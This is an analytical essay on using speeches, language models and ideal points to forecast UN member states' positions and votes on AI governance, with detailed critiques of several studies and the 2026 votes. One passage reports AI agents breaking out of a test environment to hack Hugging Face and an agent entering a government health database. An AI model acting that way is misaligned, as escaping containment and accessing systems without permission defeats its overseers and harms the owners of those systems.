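Gurciullo and Mikhaylov (2017), in *Detecting Policy Preferences and Dynamics in the UN General Debate*, trained Doc2vec on 7,310 General Debate speeches from 1970 to 2014. They stripped out digits, cut words to their stems and discarded any word that appeared fewer than five times, but kept punctuation and common words because the method needs context. Every speech ended up as a vector of 200 numbers. To compare two speeches they used cosine similarity:

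cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), it is 0. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 1, because the similarity depends only on the vectors' directions.

Gurciullo and Mikhaylov then ran one of the few direct tests of speeches against votes. For each year, they ranked all other states by how similar their speeches were to the American one and, separately, by how often they voted with the United States. They compared the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was close to zero in most years. It was weakly negative while Gorbachev led the Soviet Union, so states whose speeches were more similar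 to the American one tended to vote with the United States slightly less often.

The paper concludes that speeches and votes contain different kinds of information, and also claims that the result falsifies the idea that political texts can give insight into voting. The second claim is too strong for a test that used one measure of similarity to one country. A similarity score unrelated to policy would also have a correlation of about zero with votes, so the test can't show whether speeches contain information that votes lack or whether the method fails to capture the policy positions in them.

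Other results in the paper suggest that the vectors capture subject matter. Closeness to the words "nuclear" and "weapon" fell abruptly after Gorbachev came to power, and closeness to words about Islamist terrorism jumped in 2001. But a speech defending the invasion of Iraq and one condemning it would share a subject and much of their vocabulary, so they could easily have similar vectors. Gurciullo and Mikhaylov say that their similarity measure reflects style as well as topics.

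The same paper links countries with similar speeches into networks, which is closer to looking for blocs. The first 15 members of the European Union were more central in these networks than ten emerging economies until the 2008 financial crisis, after which the gap became unstable. The networks keep a link only if it is among the strongest 5 per cent for one of the two countries and its similarity exceeds 0.6. The researchers picked the 0.6 cut-off after several trials, and a different one might change the results.

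Cosine similarity is more promising for comparing speeches with the texts that states adopt. *Speech is silver, resolutions are gold* (Knapp, 2026) uses 15,000 Security Council speeches on humanitarian emergencies from 1990 to 2019 and measures how close each state's speeches were to the resulting resolutions, as a sign of its influence. Resolutions were more likely to reflect the preferences of the delegations that drafted them. Holding the Council's presidency brought no systematic advantage, and the five permanent members differed considerably from one another. Knapp's 74 interviews with diplomats supported the design.

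Interviews on that scale are a stronger check than most text studies attempt. They can confirm that participants in the negotiations recognise the overall pattern of positions, but they can't easily show how far off any one state's score is. Similarity between a speech and the final text could also mean that the state adapted its speech to a text it expected. The same comparison would suit the AI resolutions of 2024, which have public speeches and final texts but no recorded votes, though it would show which states shaped the wording rather than which will join the next agreement.

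### Stance coding by language models

Large language models can read a sentence with its negations intact, which removes the worst weakness of word counts. In stance coding, the researcher asks a model whether a speaker supports, opposes or is neutral about something. (Asking a model to cast a state's vote is a different exercise.)

Peez and Scherzinger (2025), in *Russia and China in UN Security Council Debates on Sanctions, 1992–2023*, give the fullest published example of estimating state positions from UN speeches. They kept all 7,191 speeches that mentioned sanctions or embargoes. GPT-4o mini sorted these into 6,044 about sanctions mandated by the UN, 620 about unilateral sanctions (any that the Security Council didn't authorise) and 527 unclear ones. Peez and Scherzinger then asked the model, without giving it examples, to score each speech 1 for support, 0 for neutral or −1 for opposition.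 A state's position is the average score of its speeches.

To check the model, one of the two researchers and an assistant each coded the same 100 speeches by hand. The model's accuracy was 76.4 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.6 between the model and a human coder and also 0.6 between the two human coders, so the model disagreed with people about as often as they disagreed with each other. Peez and Scherzinger call the agreement between the two people very high, which overstates it. Diplomats are often deliberately vague, so a better model may not agree with human coders much more often.

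According to the detailed scores in the paper's appendix, the model recognised only half of the supportive speeches, compared with 82 per cent of the opposed ones and 90 per cent of the neutral ones. Working back from these rates and the matching error rates, the only sample of 100 speeches or fewer that fits has 55 speeches, of which the human coder marked 33 as opposed, 12 as supportive and 10 as neutral. This reconstruction is not in the paper, but it has the model labelling 42 speeches correctly, which exactly matches the published accuracy of 76.4 per cent and the published kappa. Labelling every speech "opposed" would have been 60 per cent accurate, and with 55 speeches the model's accuracy has a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

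That mix is odd, because the model labelled only 11 per cent of the full collection as opposed and 63 per cent as supportive. Either the checked speeches were very untypical or the labels in the appendix are in the wrong order, in which case the model is good at identifying support and weaker on another label. Until somebody resolves this, it is hard to say which of its labels is least reliable. The overall results look more reliable. Rewording the prompt gave results that correlate at 92 per cent with the originals, and leaving out speeches that only touched on sanctions didn't change the conclusions.

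The findings are more relevant to AI than their subject suggests:

| Council members | UN sanctions: support | UN sanctions: oppose | Unilateral sanctions: support | Unilateral sanctions: oppose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, UK, US | 84% | 2% | 89% | 5% |
| Elected, Western | 77% | 2% | 82% | 14% |
| Elected, non-Western | 55% | 11% | 22% | 72% |
| China, Russia | 33% | 41% | 9% | 91% |

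Elected Security Council members from outside the West mostly support sanctions mandated by the UN and mostly oppose those imposed by a few governments on their own. Controls on chip exports are unilateral because no Security Council resolution mandates them. A government's favorable statements about UN rules for AI may therefore be a poor guide to whether it would join controls designed by the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The evidence on unilateral sanctions is more limited, with only 104 speeches from this group in 32 years, and the governments that raise the subject are probably those with a complaint.

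The method can also detect changes in one government's position. Russia opposed UN sanctions in 20 per cent of its relevant speeches from 2000 to 2009 and in 66 per cent from 2020 to 2023. Peez and Scherzinger date the shift to 2011 to 2014, when the Libyan and Syrian wars and then Western sanctions over Crimea changed Russia's view.

### What governments say about AI

Five delegations raised AI in the General Debate in 2022. In September 2026, 128 of 194 (66 per cent) did, more than spoke about climate change or human rights, according to the closing count by the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).

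The count of 128 delegations does not show what position each one took. It includes the United States, Brazil, France and South Korea once each, although their leaders took different positions. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and said his government would encourage the technology. President Lula of Brazil said that leaving AI and the big technology companies unregulated would be an unforgivable omission, and accused a handful of companies of bypassing the UN. President Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit them. President Lee of South Korea concentrated on sharing the benefits of AI and promised a global AI hub.

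Asking where leaders stand on international rules for AI would easily separate Trump from Lula. Macron and Lee are harder to place, and they matter more to a forecaster because a US-led coalition would try to recruit states like France and South Korea. Macron's call for independent computing power, for example, has no obvious place on a scale between the US and Chinese positions.

The other states are hard to tell apart because so many of them say the same thing. In 2025 Singapore called for guardrails and early, inclusive multilateral engagement, Cuba for common norms at the UN as soon as possible, and Malawi for a global framework, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*, a set of daily summaries produced by software and human editors. A year earlier Singapore had been an original sponsor of the American AI resolution, while Cuba had sponsored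 only the Chinese one. This comparison is based on public records and does not appear in any study. If states on different sponsor lists use nearly the same phrases, the label "supports international AI governance" will fit almost every state and be of almost no use for predicting coalitions.

Exchanges in the Security Council have been sharper. South Korea convened an open debate on AI there in September 2025, and the United Nations has put an automatic transcript online. On 23 September 2026, France held the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belongs in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain dangerous expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the United States and China responded with opposite positions.

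Events that summer also shaped what governments said. The UN's scientific panel on AI had just described how a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the platform Hugging Face. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. A stance score based on that week's speeches would partly measure alarm over those incidents, and that alarm can fade before a treaty opens for signature.

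Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, mostly in expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Nobody appears to have published a text-scaling study of those talks. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026) is the closest thing to an analysis of state views on military AI. It summarises five regional consultations that the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain organised in 2025, with other governments as partners. Afina, who works at the UN's disarmament research institute, attended all five.

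Afina reports that states increasingly share concerns about compliance with international law, armed groups obtaining AI weapons and escalation between nuclear powers. Many said they preferred UN processes to outside initiatives, which could explain why a government that agrees with a declaration still doesn't sign it. The consultations also asked states what had kept them from endorsing earlier declarations. The answers would help forecasters, although a government's stated reason may not be its real one. The summary describes patterns and doesn't give each state's position.

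### From words to commitments

The closest thing to evidence that speeches predict commitments comes from outside AI. In the early 2000s the United States asked individual governments to promise not to surrender American citizens to the International Criminal Court. Many refused, and in 2007 the political scientist Judith Kelley modelled which states had signed these agreements. Baturo and colleagues added to her model the state positions they had estimated from speeches using correspondence analysis.

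The study compared models with up to ten dimensions. For each number of dimensions, it left out each state in turn, fitted the model on the rest, and predicted the omitted state's outcome. Three dimensions gave the smallest errors. The third, defined by words about security and terrorism, was statistically significant, and states that stressed these topics more were more likely to sign.

The case is a good parallel to chip controls because in both, Washington pressed governments individually for a difficult concession. But it is only an illustration, as Baturo and colleagues say. They named the dimension after seeing which words loaded on it, and leaving out one state at a time is an easy test when that state's regional partners stay in the data. The words that helped with prediction were not about the court. By analogy, a government's statements about its security or China might predict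 its position on chips better than its statements about AI.

No published study appears to link what states say about AI at the UN to what they later sign or adopt, and events in September 2026 suggest that the link could be weak. The United States and China took opposite positions on AI in the Security Council, yet the Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow deal between them on AI incidents around the same time. A forecast based only on the speeches would have rated them among the pairs least likely to agree on anything.

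The test would take little work to run on the next agreement. A researcher could code each 2026 speech for its stance on a specific commitment, such as outside inspection of AI models, and publish the scores before the agreement opens for signature. Coding old speeches for an agreement already signed is riskier, because a language model trained after the signing may have the list of signatories in its training data. The 66 delegations that didn't mention AI would have no score. Treating their silence as neutrality would repeat the mistake of counting an absent state as half in agreement, so the researcher would have to estimate their positions from other evidence, such as their votes.

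## Language models as predictors of UN votes

A forecaster can predict votes without coding speeches by giving a language model a draft resolution, telling it to act as a particular country's delegate, and asking how it would vote. This is appealing for AI governance because the model responds to the wording of a new text, whereas an ideal point only summarises past votes. Most published tests use the Security Council, where 15 members vote and any of the five permanent members (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Russia and China) can veto a draft.

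### UNBench

*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang et al., 2025) introduces UNBench, four tasks based on Security Council drafts, votes and speeches from 1994 to 2024. In the co-author task, the model plays the country that wrote a draft and tries to pick its actual co-author from two to five candidates. In the voting task, it reads the draft, takes the role of one Council member, and votes in favour, votes against or abstains. In the adoption task, it predicts whether the Council adopted the draft, which requires at least nine votes in favour and no veto. In the speech task, it writes the statement a country gave on the draft, and software measures how closely the result resembles the real statement.

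The researchers tested seven language models released in 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B, the French Mistral-7B, and three small versions of Meta's Llama. They also trained two older text classifiers, BERT and DeBERTa, on earlier records and tested them on later ones. They left out the simplest baseline, predicting yes every time, which is hard to beat because members voted yes 17,020 times out of 17,430 (98 per cent), abstained 391 times and voted no 16 times.

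Because of this base rate, the main measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers within each outcome. The 16 no votes therefore count as much as all the yes votes together. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33 per cent with three outcomes and 50 per cent with two.

| Method (scores published in 2025) | Votes: accuracy | Votes: balanced accuracy | Adoption: accuracy | Adoption: balanced accuracy |
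| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict yes or adoption | about 97% | 33.3% | 94.6% | 50.0% |
| BERT | not given | 33.3% | not given | 53.7% |
| DeBERTa | not given | 33.3% | not given | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 92.2% | 67.7% | 96.8% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.1% | 66.8% | 96.6% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.5% | 69.9% | 92.6% | 57.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.7% | 35.7% | 93.5% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 55.7% | 42.6% | 86.7% | 52.9% |
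| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.8% | 32.0% | 81.5% | 54.6% |

The top row is calculated from the published scores and doesn't appear in the paper. The table omits the third Llama model because the paper lists nearly the same figures for it on both tasks, probably by mistake. The paper's main table swaps the results of the two tasks, putting GPT-4o at 82.3 per cent on votes. The table here follows the appendix, which must be right because giving the same answer every time scores 33.3 per cent with three options, not two.

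On individual votes, every language model in the table was less accurate than always predicting yes. The better models found a good share of the rare abstentions and no votes, but also raised many false alarms. The results on whether drafts were adopted are more useful. The published scores are consistent with a test set of 989 drafts, of which 53 failed. GPT-4o correctly predicted 35 of those failures and wrongly predicted 14 others, so about 70 per cent of its predicted failures were correct. Only GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more accurate than always predicting adoption, and by only about two percentage points.

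The co-author task is the closest to forecasting a coalition. GPT-4o picked the right partner 72.6 per cent of the time from two candidates and 46.4 per cent from five, compared with 50 and 20 per cent for guessing. Its skill is modest, comparable to knowing which countries usually work together.

The voting task also includes few contested drafts, where a forecaster would most want data. The voting set has 16 no votes, and every vetoed draft has at least one, so the set contains at most 16 vetoed drafts, while the adoption task includes 98 drafts that failed. France and the United Kingdom both voted yes on 1,153 of the 1,162 drafts in the voting set, which leaves very little disagreement to predict.

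### Newer models

Much stronger models were available by the time Liang and colleagues published the conference version of their paper in March 2026. That month, *UNSC-Bench* (2026) reported results for 26 models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni asked each model to vote as each permanent member on 469 drafts from 1947 to 2025, deliberately including 211 that were vetoed. They gave the models only the draft, with no voting history or debate.

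The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for yes, no and abstain. The F1 score for an outcome is high only if the model finds most of the real cases and few of its predictions of that outcome are wrong.

| Method (scores published in March 2026) | US | Russia | China | UK | France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always predict yes | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5, no country role | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
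| Llama-3.1-70B (2024), with role | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning step by step, with role | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5, with role | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The always-yes row is also a calculation, based on the published vote counts. When GPT-5 was given no role, it voted yes 95 per cent of the time and did little better than the baseline. With a role, it did far better, mostly on no votes and abstentions. France was the hardest country to predict because it voted no on only 17 of the drafts.

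These scores would probably fall in ordinary use. Vetoed drafts make up 45 per cent of this collection, but only about 5 per cent of UNBench's drafts failed. When vetoes are rare, a model that is just as good at recognising them raises many more false alarms for each veto it correctly predicts.

Nangia and colleagues also found that models had no advantage in predicting the votes of the country where they were developed. All the Chinese models they compared predicted American votes better than Chinese ones. The language of the prompt greatly affected some models' scores. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored 0.69 on American "no" votes when prompted in French and 0.00 when prompted in Russian. Nobody appears to have published vote-prediction scores for models released since that study, so these figures are best read as a lower bound on what current systems can do.

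### The answer may be in the training data

A correct answer from a language model doesn't prove that it can forecast, because its training data probably include news reports and UN records of the vote. Vetoes get the most coverage. Nangia and colleagues think their models weren't simply recalling outcomes, but accept that they can't rule out memorisation. They found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test also predicted votes better (correlations of 0.55 to 0.80, depending on the country). This evidence is ambiguous because larger models also memorise more facts, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out.

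Telling a model to ignore what it has read doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models about 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only what was known before January 2023. Some questions had been settled before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. The instruction closed only 48 per cent of the gap in Brier score between the two groups. On politics and geopolitics it closed 33 per cent, the least of any subject. Models could also benefit from later facts without mentioning them in their written reasoning, so checking the reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a model used them.

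To check whether the earlier questions were just easier, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. Difficulty can't explain that pattern, so leakage is the likelier cause.

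A clean test of vote prediction would use only votes held after the model's training cut-off and give the model no web access. Splitting the data by date isn't enough if the whole test period falls before the cut-off. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) describes this problem in forecasts of whether cancer trials would finish. A date split seemed to rule out memorisation, but every trial in the test had reached its main completion date before one model's cut-off, and all but one had done so before the other's. UNBench has the same weakness. Its split keeps the newer records out of training for BERT and DeBERTa, but not for models that had already been trained on both old and new records.

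Liang and colleagues came close to a clean test in their appendix, where they split the test set at GPT-4o's October 2023 cut-off. Balanced accuracy was 67.5 per cent on votes before the cut-off and 52.8 per cent on later ones, which the model hadn't seen. That looks like leakage, but the sample is very small. The whole voting set has only 16 no votes. If four of them fell after the cut-off, each one misclassified would lower balanced accuracy by about eight points, so two votes could account for the entire fall. Macro F1 rose slightly after the cut-off, from 0.36 to 0.38.

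For adoption, they reported almost no difference (81.6 per cent before the cut-off and 82.8 after) and concluded that this task is less sensitive to time. That conclusion is doubtful because the two groups of drafts are probably mislabelled. GPT-4o was 97.6 per cent accurate on the earlier drafts, 96.2 per cent on the later ones and 96.8 per cent overall, which is possible only if roughly half the test drafts, or more, came after October 2023. At the collection's average of 64 drafts a year, only about 8 per cent would. Giving GPT-4o the date of each draft raised the number of failed drafts it correctly identified from 35 to 43 out of 53. The date supplies useful context, but it also makes an event in the model's training data easier to identify.

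No published study appears to have run a larger clean test on UN votes. Even votes held after a model's stated cut-off may appear in its training data, because developers may add newer material late in the process. Comparing models with different cut-offs on the same votes, as Li and colleagues did, would help detect this.

### The models' own positions

A model's own leanings can also affect its forecasts. Chupilkin's chatbot experiment of July 2026 measured the leanings of four models. The prompt told each model to judge a resolution on its content, not as the representative of any country, and to answer "support", "abstain" or "oppose".

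| Model | Yes votes, all resolutions | Mean ideal point, 2001–2025 | Nearest permanent member | Distance from US | Yes votes where US voted no and China and Russia voted yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | −0.17 | Russia | 2.41 | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | −0.03 | Russia | 2.27 | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 0.24 | Russia | 2.01 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 0.79 | France | 1.46 | 36.1% |

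All four models are further from the United States than from any other permanent member, including the three that American companies built. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, is the closest of the four to the United States. The collection contains only resolutions that passed, many of which endorse goals such as ending hunger. The models tended to approve the goal where the United States objected to other parts of the resolution, so the results don't show that GPT-5 shares Russia's outlook. Chupilkin used one English prompt and one answer per resolution, and warns that a different prompt or model version could change the result.

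An earlier study supports that warning. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had versions of GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen vote as General Assembly delegates on 5,602 resolutions from 1946 to 2012. The GPT version's votes disagreed with those of Eastern European delegates and China, and the Gemini version's votes agreed less with those of the United States than with those of 180 of the 200 delegations. Even Gemini, which matched real voting best, mostly reached a kappa of only 0.2 to 0.35 with its closest countries. The two studies use different years, model versions and measures, so they don't refute each other, but one measurement of a model's lean is clearly not enough to assume it holds in other settings.

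Neither study tests whether the lean distorts forecasts for other states. It probably does so when a model has little information about a government and falls back on its default. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on rural poverty by 129 votes to 52, with one abstention, and all four of Chupilkin's models supported it. A model that predicted support from every state would get 71 per cent of the votes right but miss all 52 votes against. The risk should be greater for Togo than for Russia, because far less text exists about Togo's foreign policy, but nobody seems to have checked this.

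For the permanent members, there is direct evidence of a different bias. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, had models vote in each member's role on 66 drafts that the Council failed to adopt between 2013 and 2024. This is how GPT-4o mini's votes, averaged over three runs, compared with the real ones:

| Country | Real votes (yes / no / abstain) | GPT-4o mini (yes / no / abstain) |
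| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 33 / 27 / 6 | 49 / 11 / 5 |
| United Kingdom | 34 / 16 / 16 | 60 / 2 / 4 |
| France | 40 / 15 / 11 | 61 / 2 / 3 |
| Russia | 32 / 32 / 2 | 3 / 63 / 0 |
| China | 33 / 12 / 21 | 7 / 46 / 12 |

GPT-4o mini treated the three Western members as reliable supporters and the other two as reliable opponents. It was evidently not recalling Russia's votes from its training data. This error is especially bad for forecasting technology blocs, because it creates the two camps that the forecast is supposed to test for. A model that made this error would probably have failed to predict that the United States would vote with Russia on Ukraine in February 2025.

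The bias varies by model. Alibaba's Qwen predicted too many yes votes for Russia and China, while Llama came close to Russia's real totals. Models that reason at length did better. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest weighted F1 for four of the five countries, including 0.73 for the United States and 0.67 for China. For China, GPT-4o mini scored 0.28, and a constant yes would have scored 0.33. A follow-up, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), used five kinds of test on four models, including a newer Qwen. Overall, the results again leaned towards support for the Western members and opposition for Russia and China. Subtracting a model's average error on past votes might help, but the size of the bias changes with the task, so a correction estimated on sanctions drafts might not carry over to AI.

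### Compared with an ideal point threshold

An ideal point model makes the same forecast by choosing a cutoff on the scale and predicting yes for every state on one side and no for every state on the other. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) reports that a standard model got 31 of 408 votes wrong, or 7.6 per cent, on one bill in the US Congress. A researcher can list those 31 legislators and look for what they had in common. A language model's mistakes are harder to diagnose because they may come from the prompt, the language it is written in, the model version or a stereotype about the country.

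But the 7.6 per cent figure makes the method look better than it is, because the model used the votes on that bill to place the line. Before a vote, a forecaster has to use the line from a similar earlier resolution. This works well for resolutions that come back every year, though for those it may be enough to predict that each state will repeat its last vote. In 2025 that rule would have been right every time for the 104 countries that changed none of their votes. None of the language model studies above compares its results with that rule.

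Reading the text should help most when there is no comparable earlier vote, as with a first resolution on AI, or when states disagree over a detail, as with the tied amendment on disability rights. Ideal points can rank states on such an amendment, but they can't predict that it will split the Assembly in half. A language model can compare the wording with and without the amendment, although no study has tested whether it would identify what divides states.

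The two approaches could be combined by having a language model estimate where the line will fall and using ideal points to sort the states around it. The nearest published attempt, by Choi and colleagues, gave models past votes as well as text. They retrieved similar earlier drafts, had the model vote on them, showed it how the country actually voted and what its delegate said, and then asked about the new draft. This raised GPT-4o mini's score for China from 0.28 to 0.44 and for Russia from 0.41 to 0.59. But it cut Llama's score for Russia from 0.72 to 0.54 and lowered most scores for Mistral and Qwen, perhaps because the prompts became too long for them.

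No published study appears to compare a language model with an ideal point threshold on the same UN votes. Such a study could use the Assembly session that opened in September 2025, which offers roughly 30,000 individual choices by states, all made after both GPT-5.1's stated cut-off and the end of the current ideal point series. A researcher could use both methods to estimate a probability for every state on every text, add a baseline in which each state repeats its last vote, and compare the Brier scores separately for recurring and new resolutions.

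## Test on the recorded General Assembly votes about AI

Only about ten UN texts on AI have gone to a recorded vote, and most of those concern weapons. Two votes from 2026 deal with AI governance more broadly. On 12 February the General Assembly appointed the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. In late November its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. A forecaster who always predicted yes would have been right about almost every vote in February but wrong more often than right in November, so the November vote is a much better test of whether a state's voting record helps predict its vote.

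### The vote on the scientific panel

In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and report annually on what research shows about AI's opportunities and risks. The Dialogue is a forum in which governments discuss the subject. The United States could easily have asked for a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the Assembly voted at the same meeting on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and the United States cast the only vote against.

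Six months later the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) quotes the American representative calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The result contains very little information about preferences on AI. Always predicting yes is right for 117 of the 121 votes cast, or 97 per cent. Giving every state a 97 per cent probability of voting yes would produce a Brier score of 0.03, which a better method could barely improve.

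The other 72 members, 37 per cent of the total, recorded no vote, whereas the average member missed 8 per cent of votes in 2024. The speeches suggest that most of the 72 were not hiding opposition. Uruguay, speaking for the more than 130 members of the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the 27 EU members and 15 other states, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Israel. The two statements cover all but about twenty UN members, so at least 50 of the 72 belonged to a group whose speaker either welcomed the panel or regretted the vote. Group statements don't bind their members, though. Paraguay belongs to the Group of 77 but voted no.

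Ukraine abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, not because of AI policy. It was one of the 15 states that joined the Cypriot statement, and its delegate told the Assembly that Ukraine supported the panel but had serious reservations about the nominee. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies the nominee as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Ukraine cited links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank, and a possible conflict of interest. An ideal point model would wrongly place Ukraine slightly closer to the American position on AI because of this abstention.

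Israel and Argentina, the two states closest to the United States in recent voting, neither voted no nor abstained. Israel had signed the statement welcoming the panel. The governments that backed the panel wanted different things from it. The United Kingdom asked the members to publish rules on how they would handle evidence and disagreement. China wanted them to treat capacity-building (help for countries with little AI of their own) as a core issue, and Iran asked that developing countries be heard. The count of 117 yes votes does not show these differences, which would matter in negotiating any later agreement.

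### The Russian draft of November 2026

The Russian text covers only non-military AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), it affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI and development and addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). One of its 13 points requires respect for human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American-led resolution of March 2024, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, has nearly the same sentence.

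Reports disagree about the number of abstentions. EconoTimes gives 47 and cites the UN's own press release. Kommersant and Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) give 42, and both rely on the account of Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador. The higher figure is very probably right. It makes 183 votes cast, the same as on a text about sand and dust storms in the same batch and one fewer than on a text about trade, while 42 would make 178. (The trade text also drew 47 abstentions, so a copying slip is possible, but the turnout figures make it unlikely.)

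With 47 abstentions, always predicting yes is right for 79 of 183 votes, or 43 per cent. Forecasting the base rate of yes votes for every state would give a Brier score of 0.25, no better than answering 0.5 every time.

The subject alone can't explain the split. A year earlier, the same committee approved a resolution on information technology and development by 174 votes to 2 (United Nations, 2025). Argentina and the United States opposed it, and Israel abstained.

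Many of the objections in 2026 were about procedure:

| Speaker | Vote or side | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Against | The draft favoured particular technologies and approaches |
| Ireland, for the EU | Against | It broke an earlier commitment and tried to steer a separate UN digital process before talks on substance had begun |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus |
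| Canada, with Australia and New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured money for poorer countries to take part in the second Global Dialogue |
| Mexico | In favour | Wanted respect for the mandates already given to the panel and the dialogue |
| Cuba | In favour | Developing countries need a real role in making AI and its rules |

Chumakov called the Western objections pretexts for putting off important decisions, especially on sharing technology and on development aid. He may be partly right, since procedure is a convenient reason to oppose a text that a government dislikes for other reasons. It is just as plausible that many governments opposed the draft because Russia wrote it. Nobody can tell from the tally which of these motives governments had.

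The November vote could mislead a forecaster because the United States and the European Union voted the same way despite opposite views of the UN's role. In February the United States had rejected the panel and the dialogue as overreach, while the EU had welcomed them. In November both voted against a text that addressed support for the two bodies, but the EU objected that Russia was interfering with a UN process, which implies that it wants the process to work. An ideal point model treats the two no votes as identical and moves the United States and the EU closer together. Given what both said in February, the November vote is weak evidence that they would agree on international rules for AI.

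The countries that voted yes were no more uniform. Russia, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea had all voted earlier in 2026 against reappointing the UN human rights chief, but sponsored a text with a strong human rights clause. Mexico voted for the same text but warned its authors not to tamper with the new bodies.

The plenary is due to take up the Russian draft in December 2026. The best forecast of that vote is the committee vote, because the same 193 members decide both. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023* (2023) shows how little the vote can change between the two, even on a contested text. A resolution on nuclear proliferation in the Middle East passed the committee by 148 to 6 with 28 abstentions, and the plenary by 151 to 6 with 27. The Russian draft should therefore pass with about 80 votes, though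 a few delegations may well switch or stay away.

### A test with one threshold

The November vote can be used to test the alignment score, which runs from 1 at the American position to −1 at the Chinese one. The prediction rule has to be simple enough that nobody can tune it to fit, so it uses zero, the midpoint between the two positions, as the threshold. States with a 2023 score above zero are predicted to vote no on the Russian draft, and all others to vote yes. The test is out of sample because the scores come from votes cast about two years or more before the committee met.

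Press reports allow a reasonable guess at how 19 states voted, if a speech against the draft counts as a no and sponsorship or a speech in favour counts as a yes. Germany and the Netherlands represent the EU, because including all 27 members would mostly count one joint decision 27 times.

| State | 2023 score | Rule predicts | What the state did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1.00 | No | Spoke against | Hit |
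| United Kingdom | 0.73 | No | Spoke against | Hit |
| Germany | 0.33 | No | Objected through the EU | Hit |
| Netherlands | 0.23 | No | Objected through the EU | Hit |
| Japan | 0.03 | No | Voted no | Hit |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Above 0 | No | Objected jointly | 3 hits |
| Norway, Switzerland | Above 0 | No | Voted no | 2 hits |
| Mexico | Below 0 | Yes | Voted yes | Hit |
| Zambia | Below 0 | Yes | Abstained | Miss |
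| Paraguay | Below 0 | Yes | Voted no | Miss |
| Cuba | −0.88 | Yes | Spoke in favour | Hit |
| Russia | −0.91 | Yes | Introduced the draft | Hit |
| Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua, North Korea | Below 0 | Yes | Co-sponsored | 4 hits |

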